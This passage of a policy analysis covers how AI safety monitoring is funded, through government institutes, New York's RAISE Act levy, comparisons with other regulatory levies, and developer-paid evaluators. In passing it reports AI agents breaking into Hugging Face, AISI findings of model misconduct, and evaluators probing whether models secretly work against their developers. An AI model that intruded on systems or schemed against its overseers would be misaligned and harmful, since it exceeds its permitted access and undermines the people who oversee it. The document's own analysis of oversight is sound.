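It is reasonable to keep test questions secret, along with details that could help someone repeat an attack, but this hardly justifies withholding every result. By publishing success rates for Mythos Preview, AISI warned people without teaching anyone how to attack. When only officials can see a result, taxpayers still pay for the test, but a bank benefits only if an official passes the warning on.

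Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that its reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid insecure models. His examples are all evaluations of Chinese models, and they point to the danger that a government willing to publish the flaws of foreign products may be reluctant to publish those of its own country's companies.

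White House involvement has since grown. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions. AP also found people who thought the change could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Both benefits are plausible, given how little CAISI's tests counted in the export decision. But officials who answer to the president's advisers will find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses the president.

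### Britain, the European Union and Canada

Britain spends much more. AP puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, and Transformer says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, counting the loan. Both comparisons imply $80 million to $90 million a year. AISI also has more than three times CAISI's staff. When the British government set up the institute in 2023, it promised to maintain annual funding at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show a continuing need. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports a further £120 million in the Budget of October 2026. Spread over three years, that would add £40 million a year, an increase of more than half.

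AISI still cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, and the British state needs companies' help even when it has a large budget. The same Budget gave £165 million to a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology industry's trade association techUK, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the initiative up to £200 million in model credits and access.

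The European Union instead started with legal powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If the documents are not enough, or if it is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate a model itself and require access to it, including its source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The Commission set aside about €46 million to establish the office in 2024, and the office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on research funding and industrial policy. The office will learn little from access to models if too few of its staff can test them.

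Canada's institute is smaller, but its funding has been committed for a longer period. In 2024 the government announced C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year, much of it for outside researchers. The institute can plan research several years ahead, which CAISI cannot easily do, but it doesn't have enough money to test all the important models and has no power to demand access to them.

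| Body | Public money | Staff | Length of commitment | Power to demand a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | About $15 million in fiscal 2026; about $10 million a year since October | About 40 at most on 2026 funding (implied) | One year, now a stopgap | None |
| AISI (United Kingdom) | $80–90 million a year (implied), plus £120 million announced in 2026 | More than three times CAISI's | Conditional promise to 2030 | None |
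| AI Office (European Union) | About €46 million to set up | More than 125 in 2025, across all its work | Within the EU's seven-year budget | Yes, with fines |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$10 million a year on average | Small core, with outside researchers | Five years from 2024 | None |

None of the four has ample testing staff, secure funding and legal access. Britain could probably have all three soonest, since it already has an experienced team, and passing a law to give that team legal powers takes less time than building one.

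### Buying tests and tracking incidents

A government that cannot hire enough specialists can pay outside evaluators to do the work. The evaluators then don't depend on the developers they test for money, and they can offer salaries that a civil service could not. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, divided into lots that included biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In 2023 the British government taskforce that became AISI hired outside groups, including the organisation now called METR.

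In its budget estimates for CAISI, the Institute for Progress sets aside 10% of spending on personnel and overhead for outside contracts and grants. Calculated from its totals, that is about $7 million a year for a fully equipped CAISI and about $2 million for a limited one. The institute also suggests that other federal agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI as a stopgap.

Contracting also has drawbacks. A public tender can take months, but a developer may give evaluators only days with a new model, so the government has to sign general contracts in advance and call on them when a model arrives. The government also needs enough experts of its own to tell good testing from bad. An evaluator that also sells to OpenAI still has a reason to keep OpenAI happy when it works for the government. A contract can require the evaluator to disclose such clients or bar it from testing their models,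 but there are so few evaluators that a strict ban may leave nobody to hire.

Governments also pay for some incident tracking. The OECD, which runs a database of AI incidents reported in the news, gets its core budget from compulsory contributions by member countries, partly in equal shares and partly according to the size of their economies. Individual programmes can also depend on voluntary grants, which are easier to stop. The database costs far less than an office that investigates each case because it relies on software and public news.

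An American bill, H.R. 9333, would have NIST run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws, with a national database. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0. The House also wants to cut NIST's laboratory budget by 14%, so without new money the database and CAISI, NIST's AI centre, would have to share what remains. Britain has set aside money for similar work. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit that will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

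### Sharing the cost between countries

Countries can free-ride on an international monitor just as companies can on a domestic one. International bodies deal with this through assessed contributions, where members agree on a formula and each owes its share. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, divides a regular budget of more than €400 million a year among its members this way. Its formula follows the United Nations scale, which mainly reflects national income, and a country's bill does not depend on how many nuclear plants it has. The agency has also long charged poorer members a reduced share of inspection costs.

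The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state that possesses chemical weapons to pay for destroying them. The state must also pay for verification of their storage and destruction, unless the executive council of the treaty's organisation decides otherwise. Assessed contributions cover most other costs, including inspections of the chemical industry. The rule on chemical weapons charges the states that create the risk, whereas the IAEA's formula comes closest to charging countries by their ability to pay.

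Suppose an international AI monitor costs $20 million a year, which is within the range that Bollinger and colleagues propose. It spends half of that inspecting ten developers, six in the United States and four in China, at $1 million each. On the current UN scale, the United States pays 22%, China 20% and Britain 4%. If countries split the whole budget on that scale, the United States would pay $4.4 million, China $4 million and Britain $0.8 million. If host countries instead paid for the inspections of their own developers, and all countries split the rest on the UN scale, the United States would pay $8.2 million, China $6 million and Britain $0.4 million.

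The second formula is fairer to countries without frontier developers, and a host government could recover the money from its companies. But the two governments with the most to hide from the monitor would provide 71% of its budget, compared with 42% under the UN scale.

Treaty bodies have few ways to punish a member that doesn't pay. Under both the IAEA's statute and the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member loses its vote once its arrears reach two years' contributions. If the monitor in the example applied a similar rule to all its charges, the United States could owe $16.4 million, or 82% of the monitor's annual budget, before losing its vote. In 2001 the chemical weapons organisation ran short of cash and cut back its inspections, partly because states with stockpiles were slow to reimburse it. A monitor could guard against late payment by holding a reserve or collecting inspection charges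 in advance.

A veto can end a monitor. In 2015 the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a decision, set up a joint investigation with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In October 2017 the investigators blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack that April. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of their mandate, which expired that November. In June 2018 the OPCW's member states, none of which has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself. If an AI monitor needed regular renewal by the Security Council, the United States or China could end it, since both are permanent members. Majority voting would avoid this, but a country that lost the vote could still refuse inspectors or stop paying.

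A smaller coalition could easily afford to start monitoring. Britain's extra £120 million for AISI would cover the $20 million-a-year monitor for more than seven years. Without American or Chinese participation, however, the monitor would have to rely mostly on public evidence and what its members could learn themselves.

### Public money and political control

The clearest advantage of tax funding is that an institute can publish bad news about a developer without losing a client. AISI's 2026 reports described misconduct by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and a failure of AISI's own security. A testing company that depended on those developers for contracts would have had a financial reason to soften the findings about their models, and it might have left out its own security failure to protect its reputation.

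Governments also have interests in AI beyond safety. NIST's budget presentation says that more money for CAISI would promote the "technological and marketplace dominance" of the United States over foreign competitors. An institute with that goal may go easy on American developers even if they pay it nothing. Companies can also lobby over CAISI's budget. OpenAI has urged the government to give CAISI more money and responsibility, and a developer wary of CAISI could lobby for less. H.R. 9363 would have officials study moving CAISI out of NIST, but CAISI would stay within the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. Some lawmakers have considered other departments, such as Energy, State or War. This might reduce the conflict between monitoring AI and promoting business, but a national security department would probably be more secretive.

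Defenders of tax funding can reply that elected representatives can question a public body, whereas outsiders have no such right with a private evaluator. Members of both parties have supported CAISI, and Congress began asking in August why it had stopped publishing. Yet CAISI was still silent in November, more than four months after Budd's letter. Legislators can also examine classified work in closed sessions, which is valuable, but those sessions give no information to a hospital deciding whether to trust a model.

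Obernolte wants to protect CAISI from political reversal by writing it into law. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that he told a hearing it is unhealthy for each administration to create a brand-new agency. Permanent status would make abolition harder and might reassure recruits. But in 2026 CAISI lost two directors, its public voice and probably a third of its funding without being abolished. To prevent a repeat, a law would have to set a deadline for publishing each result, allow exceptions only for details that could help an attacker, and require CAISI to tell Congress what it had withheld and why.

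Longer grants would help with hiring, as Canada's five-year commitment shows, but politicians can still withdraw them. Congress took back $100 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, and Britain's promise to AISI holds only while ministers accept that the need continues. A levy continues until the legislature changes it, whereas an annual appropriation ends unless the legislature renews it. New York has chosen a levy and will fund a reporting office with developers' fees.

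## Mandatory fees on AI developers

A levy is a compulsory charge on companies in one industry, imposed under a published rule for a stated purpose. A levy for AI monitoring would move the cost from taxpayers to developers while leaving a public body in charge of the work.

### How a levy works

Most regulatory levies start from a budget. An agency estimates its costs, some higher authority approves the total, and the agency divides it among the companies that owe. Writing B for the budget and x for whatever the levy measures, such as revenue, company i pays

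Fᵢ = B × xᵢ ÷ (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

where n is the number of companies liable. The agency knows how much money it will get, but no company knows its bill until all the others have reported their figures. The alternative is a fixed rate, such as 0.1% of sales. Companies can then predict their bills, but the agency's income follows the industry's fortunes. AI sales are growing so fast that a fixed rate could soon raise far more than a monitor needs, and a slump would cut the monitor's budget even if its workload stayed the same.

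Legislators also have to set the threshold above which developers must pay. A low threshold brings in companies whose fees barely cover the cost of collecting them, while a high one exempts small developers and leaves only a few payers.

Finally, someone has to collect the fees and deal with companies that don't pay. Interest and fines work if they cost a company more than it gains by paying late. Making payment a condition of doing business is a stronger measure. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require payment in advance and to specify what happens to unused balances and the debts of insolvent companies.

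### What to base the charge on

The choice of x can make a company's bill several times larger or smaller. Suppose four developers share a $30 million budget. Developer A has half the industry's revenue but releases few models. Developer D has 5% of the revenue and a single model, which takes as many hours to review as all of A's.

| Developer | By revenue | By computing power | By number of models | By hours of review |
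|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $15 million | $12 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| B | $9 million | $12 million | $12 million | $9 million |
| C | $4.5 million | $4.5 million | $9 million | $9 million |
| D | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $3 million | $6 million |

Revenue is hard to fake because accountants already audit it, but it is difficult to decide which revenue to count. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, while OpenAI took in about $13 billion. If fees were based on total revenue, Alphabet would pay about thirty times as much as OpenAI, although the two companies' models need similar amounts of testing. Counting only revenue from AI would be fairer, but nobody can say exactly how much of Google's search income comes from AI.

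The computing power used to train a model roughly indicates what it can do, and so how much testing it needs. But a regulator can't easily check a developer's figures, and a developer can get much of a large model's ability with a fraction of the computing by training a small model on the large one's answers. Models are easy to count, but developers could lower the count by calling new models updates. Kalkar and colleagues suggest setting fees by bands of expected workload instead, which would account for model families, major changes and how complex the assessment is.

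Charging by hours of review would match the agency's costs most closely, and A would no longer pay for most of D's testing. But hourly fees would also discourage developers from reporting problems, because they would be billed for the time spent investigating them. The agency would also have no reason to work quickly. A sensible compromise would be to split the standing costs by revenue and charge by the hour only for scheduled tests of new models, not for investigating incidents.

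### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is the main example of an AI law that charges developers a mandatory fee. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The levy falls on "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Under the final text from the New York State Senate, such a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs.

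The disclosure statement is mostly a registration form. It lists the company's business names and addresses, three contacts for the state, and the company's main owners. A privately held company must list everyone who has held a stake of 5% or more in the past five years, but a publicly traded company lists only owners of at least 50%. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the details change materially.

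The levy pays for the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of New York's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT will take incident reports from developers and the public, collect summaries of developers' risk assessments for internal use of their own models, and publish a list of registered companies. From 2028 it will also write an annual report with anonymous, combined data on incidents. The act does not require DIGIT to test any models, so the levy funds incident monitoring but not capability testing. A new state centre at Binghamton University will do independent evaluations, but The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it is backed by $55 million in donations and capital.

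New York has budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to carry out the act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report. Congress gives CAISI about the same amount each year to test models for the whole country. DIGIT has started slowly, announcing its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

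Under the act, developers pay "pro rata shares" of the office's direct and indirect costs, but the act does not specify what the shares are proportional to. If six companies registered and split $10.4 million equally, each would pay about $1.7 million. If the shares were based on total revenue, Alphabet and other very large companies would pay nearly all of it. The act also sets no limit on the total.

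DIGIT can settle the formula by regulation. By late November it had opened a registration portal, and the department had issued guidance on when to file the quarterly risk summaries. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) said developers would also need to attend to assessment payments, but gave no amounts. The department's charges on virtual currency businesses are a likely model for the billing. The department bills these businesses quarterly based on estimated costs, then corrects the total at the end of the year.

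The penalties for not paying look weak. After a hearing, the office can charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file a statement or correct a false one, or $365,000 a year. It can also charge an amount equal to the assessments owed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) interprets this second charge as recovery of the unpaid money. If that is right, a company that files on time but pays late risks little beyond its original bill. The ban on operating without paying is a much bigger threat, if the state is willing to enforce it. The Paypers reports that a spokesperson would not detail how the state would act against companies that fail to register.

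Few other AI laws charge developers in this way. California's SB 53 uses the same thresholds but has no levy. It also has no disclosure statement, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes. Early drafts of SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a new state division charge fees, but legislators dropped the division before the final vote. The EU's AI Act doesn't charge developers an annual fee for supervision either.

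A bill introduced in October, the RAISE Act 2.0, would extend New York's law to companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). This threshold is meant to cover well-funded companies that have not yet released a product. If New York based its levy on revenue, a company with nothing to sell would owe nothing, so the state would need to base the charge on spending or at least set a minimum fee. The bill would also require state-licensed examiners to check developers' safety practices, which would cost much more than receiving reports.

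The levy's future also depends on the federal government. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls New York's law a prime target. If a court struck down the whole act, DIGIT would lose both its income and its duties.

### When the largest payer leaves

A levy on a handful of companies depends heavily on each of them. In the revenue column of the table above, A, B, C and D have 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of sales and pay $15 million, $9 million, $4.5 million and $1.5 million. If A leaves the jurisdiction and the budget stays at $30 million, the other three companies' bills double to $18 million, $9 million and $3 million, even though they have done nothing different.

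When a company with a share s of the fee base leaves, everyone else's bill is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − s). If only D left, the other companies' bills would rise by about 5%. If A and then B left, C would pay $22.5 million and D $7.5 million, five times their original bills. Under a fixed rate, the remaining companies' bills would not change, but the monitor would lose half its income when A left.

Few developers would leave a large market just to avoid the fee. If A sold $10 billion of AI services a year and made 4% of those sales in New York, it would be giving up $400 million in sales to save $15 million. A threat to leave is more plausible if A also dislikes the rest of the law. A developer may also stop paying because it goes bankrupt, falls below the revenue threshold or is challenging the bill in court. Even a company that doesn't intend to leave gains influence by supplying half the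 monitor's budget, because the monitor's managers know how much money a dispute with it would cost them.

A reserve would let the monitor raise the other developers' fees gradually if A left. With $15 million in reserve, it could collect $20 million from them in the first year, $25 million in the second and the full $30 million in the third, using the reserve to cover the shortfall. Adding 10% to every bill would build up that reserve in five years. The reserve would not help much if A left in the second year, so a new levy needs a loan or a tax-funded grant to start the reserve.

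Charging a wider range of companies would directly reduce the dependence on one large payer. Suppose cloud companies and large business users of AI paid half of the $30 million. A's share of the total would fall to 25%, and its departure would raise the other bills by a third instead of doubling them. But a bank that uses a model creates less of the risk than the company that trained it, and collecting small fees from many companies costs money.

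A national levy would be harder to escape than a state one because developers can leave New York more easily than the United States. It would also avoid duplication. The RAISE Act lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following equivalent federal rules, if DIGIT designates them, but the developer would still owe its share of DIGIT's costs. If ten states copied New York, developers could be funding ten offices to read much the same reports.

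### Levies in other industries

Regulators have used levies for decades, and four of those levies are close enough to AI monitoring to be useful comparisons. The size and number of payers vary among them.

| Levy | Who pays | Basis of the charge | Recent size | Who settles the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug user fees | Drug companies | Applications and products on sale | Well over $1 billion a year | Congress, after talks between regulator and industry |
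| US audit overseer | Listed companies and brokers | Market value; brokers' capital | Budget of about $362 million for 2026 | Securities and Exchange Commission |
| EU platform fee | Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million EU users | Monthly users, with a cap tied to profit | About €58 million in 2024 | European Commission |
| Influenza framework | Makers of flu vaccines, drugs and tests | Sales of flu products | $28 million a year | Half the network's estimated running costs in 2010 |

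### Drug user fees and the price of speed

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fees to help pay for reviews of their products. In fiscal 2026, the fee for a full application was about $4.7 million, and companies paid about $442,000 a year for each prescription product on the market. Industry fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs. Congress kept some public money in the system by letting the FDA collect the fees only if tax funding stays above a set floor.

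The fees sped up drug approval, as the industry wanted. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues concluded in 2003 that the extra staff mattered much more than where the money came from. If that is right, tax money would have shortened approval times by a similar amount, had Congress been willing to provide it.

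In return for the fees, the FDA promised to meet deadlines. It aims to finish 90% of standard reviews of new drugs within ten months of accepting the application. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later, which suggests that reviewers had rushed. FDA staff disputed some of the data. The Government Accountability Office found that the share of drugs companies later withdrew for safety reasons rose only slightly overall, from 3.1% of those approved in the eight years before the fees to 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after.

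Critics have a better case when they argue that fees can skew a regulator's priorities. The FDA negotiates its goals with the industry every five years, before Congress renews the fees, and under the first two agreements the money could go only towards reviewing drugs before approval, not towards monitoring patients afterwards. Congress loosened this restriction in 2002 and again in 2007, three years after Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx because it increased the risk of heart attacks. An AI levy that paid only for tests before release would leave the same gap in monitoring after release.

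Congress must renew the fees every five years, which also gives the industry leverage. The current fees expire in September 2027, and the FDA would have to lay off reviewers if Congress let them lapse. The fees also do not fully protect the agency from budget fights. During the government shutdown of late 2025, it operated on fees it had already collected but could not accept new applications that required a fee.

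AI developers have less reason to cooperate than drug companies do. A drug company pays because it cannot sell without approval, so faster reviews are worth millions to it. DIGIT does not approve models, so a developer would not get anything sooner by paying more. This removes the pressure on DIGIT to rush, but it also gives developers little reason to support a larger budget.

### The audit overseer's many payers

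The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American public companies. Congress created it in 2002, after auditors failed to stop large frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Audit firms pay it modest fees, but most of its money comes from audited companies with market values above $75 million, which pay in proportion to that value.

The PCAOB's fee spreads the cost over thousands of payers, so a company with 1% of the total market value could leave the stock exchange and raise everyone else's bill by only about 1%. The PCAOB has usually kept a reserve equal to about five months' spending. Non-payment is rare because the board's rules bar an auditor from giving a clean opinion on a company's accounts while the company's fee is overdue, and a listed company needs that opinion far more than it needs the money. New York could similarly refuse to list a developer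 as registered until it had paid, but this would work only if customers and investors cared about the list.

Secure funding has not made the board independent of politics. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its budget, appoints its members and can remove them. For 2026 the SEC approved a budget of about $362 million, down from about $400 million the year before, and large pay cuts for the members. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate's rules on budget bills blocked the proposal.

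Funding oversight through a third party did not prevent capture either. Former PCAOB employees who had joined the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and in 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty over the leak and other misconduct. The leak depended on staff moving between the overseer and the firms it inspected. AI monitors also recruit from developers, and a levy would not change that.

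### The EU platform fee in court

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges very large online platforms and search engines for the cost of supervising them. The fee depends mainly on how many people in the EU use a service each month. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit for the previous year, and the Commission adds any resulting shortfall to the other providers' fees, up to their own caps.

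Meta and TikTok sued over the fees for 2023. Meta objected that loss-making companies paid nothing, however many users they had, and that profitable companies had to make up the difference. TikTok challenged the way the Commission counted users. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled both companies' fee decisions on a narrower ground, because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the individual decisions. It should have adopted the method as a general rule, through a procedure that lets the European Parliament and national governments object. The court left the fees in place for up to twelve months while the Commission corrected this, so the companies were not refunded immediately.

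The ruling is a warning for New York, where the act does not set a basis for calculating each developer's share. DIGIT would be safer if it published a formula for comment and adopted it as a regulation before billing anyone. Meta's complaint is also more serious in AI than in social media, because some frontier developers have lost billions of dollars a year while building the most capable models. A cap tied to profit would exempt them and charge their profitable rivals extra.

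### Sharing the cost of watching for flu

The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates a network of laboratories in well over 100 countries that collect flu viruses and look for dangerous new strains. Vaccine makers rely on the network's samples and findings to decide what to make. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu, objecting that companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Four years of negotiation led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011, under which manufacturers that use the network contribute half of its running costs.

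WHO estimated those costs at about $56.5 million for 2010 and set the industry's share at $28 million a year. Manufacturers decided among themselves how to divide it, with larger sellers of flu products paying more. After administrative costs, WHO spends most of the money on preparing poorer countries' laboratories and health systems, and sets aside about 30% for responding to a pandemic.

Under an AI version, developers could pay half the cost of a shared incident database and governments the rest. A fixed sum is easy to agree on and hard for any one company to bargain down, but it goes out of date. American prices have risen by about half since 2010, so $28 million buys roughly a third less than it did then. An AI monitor's costs would probably grow much faster than prices, so the amount would need a review every year or two.

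WHO cannot fine a manufacturer that refuses to contribute. The arrangement has lasted partly because vaccine makers need the viruses that the network's laboratories find, each of which could lead to a product, and because a new strain is nobody's fault. An AI incident, however, usually embarrasses the developer whose model caused it. New York was right to make its fee compulsory, because a voluntary fund would depend on developers' willingness to pay for bad news about themselves.

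## AI developers hiring their own evaluators

AI developers pay outside evaluators to test their models, and some of the findings are unfavorable. These contracts require no legislation and no formula for dividing the cost, but they leave most decisions about the test to the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the public rarely sees the contracts' terms and that developers can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

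### From choosing an evaluator to renewing the contract

A developer choosing an evaluator can read each candidate's past reports, which give it a fair idea of how strict each one is. Suppose five honest evaluators would rate a model's risk at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 out of ten. If the developer guesses their leanings correctly, it can hire the one who would rate it 3. Although nobody has lied, the public sees a score well below the evaluators' average of 5.

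The developer and the evaluator then agree on scope and time. A developer might ask for a test of a model's hacking skills but leave out how its own staff use the model. Short contracts also make mild findings more likely, because an evaluator finds less when it runs out of time or computing power, as AISI's experience with token limits showed.

OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, and two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. METR took no payment for this work, so the time limit came from OpenAI's control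 over access, and a fee would not have removed it.

If a developer pays an evaluator a fixed fee, each extra day spent following a lead reduces the evaluator's profit. An hourly fee avoids this, but the developer has to approve the extra hours. The developer usually also comments on a draft of the report. Some comments correct mistakes, while others suggest milder wording, such as saying that safeguards "could be stronger" when the draft says they failed. An evaluator who has worked with the developer's staff for months may sincerely think the milder wording is fairer.

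Finally, the developer decides whether to hire the evaluator again. Write k for the extra chance of losing the client after a harsh report, V for the profit that the client would otherwise bring, d for the chance that someone later exposes a softened report, and R for what exposure would cost the evaluator. An evaluator that cares only about money gains by softening its report when

k × V > d × R

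Suppose an AI developer would bring its evaluator $8 million in future profit, a harsh report raises the chance of losing the developer as a client by 30 percentage points, and being caught softening the report would cost the evaluator $10 million. An honest report then has an expected cost of $2.4 million, so softening it is more profitable if the chance of being caught is below 24%. If the evaluator also has other business with the developer worth $50 million in profit, the expected cost of an honest report rises to $17.4 million, and softening it is more profitable even if the evaluator is certain to be caught.

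The market can produce the same result even if evaluators don't think this way, because those that upset their clients lose business to those that don't. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC (2026) that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

The pressure can also push towards more dramatic findings. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that dramatic results about a model's capabilities may help its developer by supporting the developer's claim to be close to very powerful AI. A developer may therefore welcome a report that its model is extremely good at hacking and resist one that its safeguards don't work.

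### Anthropic and Accenture

The largest direct arrangement so far is between Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Six days later Anthropic named Accenture as the first. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes trying to make models misbehave, checking whether they act as intended and testing their safeguards.

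Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Spread evenly, that is $400 million a year in total, nearly five times what the Institute for Progress thinks a fully equipped CAISI would cost. But the figure is an expectation, not a contract price, and it could include training staff or building software. Accenture described the same money more loosely, as investment "in AI safety".

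Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, citing the work's importance and urgency. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes Anthropic's view that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Anthropic proposed this in a June policy framework, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. The deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. Anthropic admitted that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

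Critics have more reason to worry about Accenture's other dealings with Anthropic than about the evaluation fee. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two companies have also had a commercial partnership since December 2025, and Anthropic promoted its services to banks, health companies and governments. Accenture therefore earns more when businesses trust Claude, and a damaging report from Faculty could hurt those sales.

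The fee is small for a company of Accenture's size. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would receive $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. The fee may matter more to Faculty's managers, since the contract is probably one of their biggest.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what independence requires. At a minimum, they wrote, frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment or reward should depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. The researchers did not object to developers paying evaluators under these conditions. A contract can easily specify that payment won't depend on findings, but this is hard to enforce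 because a developer never has to explain why it did not renew.

Anthropic later wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially. A small firm that only evaluated Anthropic's models would pass the letter's test on other business but fail Anthropic's test on dependence. Accenture would fail the letter's test but pass the one on dependence.

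### OpenAI's agreements and the White House accord

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly matched Amodei's promise. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

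OpenAI does not pay all four evaluators. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies. But OpenAI chose all four and agreed separate terms with each. Apollo's terms are the best known. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. That is two years of one person's work, which would cost about $700,000 at the Institute for Progress's rate per employee.

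OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which staff Apollo interviews. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from the reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so that readers at least know where the gaps are.

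Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI this much control. thezvi thinks the four choices are good but that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The choice of evaluators counts in OpenAI's favour, since a company seeking only an easy verdict would be unlikely to pick METR or Apollo. But even good evaluators can miss problems if they cannot choose what to examine.

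Evaluators also rely on employees who feel free to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC, but whatever the reason, the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators.

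Developers also have a political reason to sign such agreements. In late September President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Each company promises technical controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

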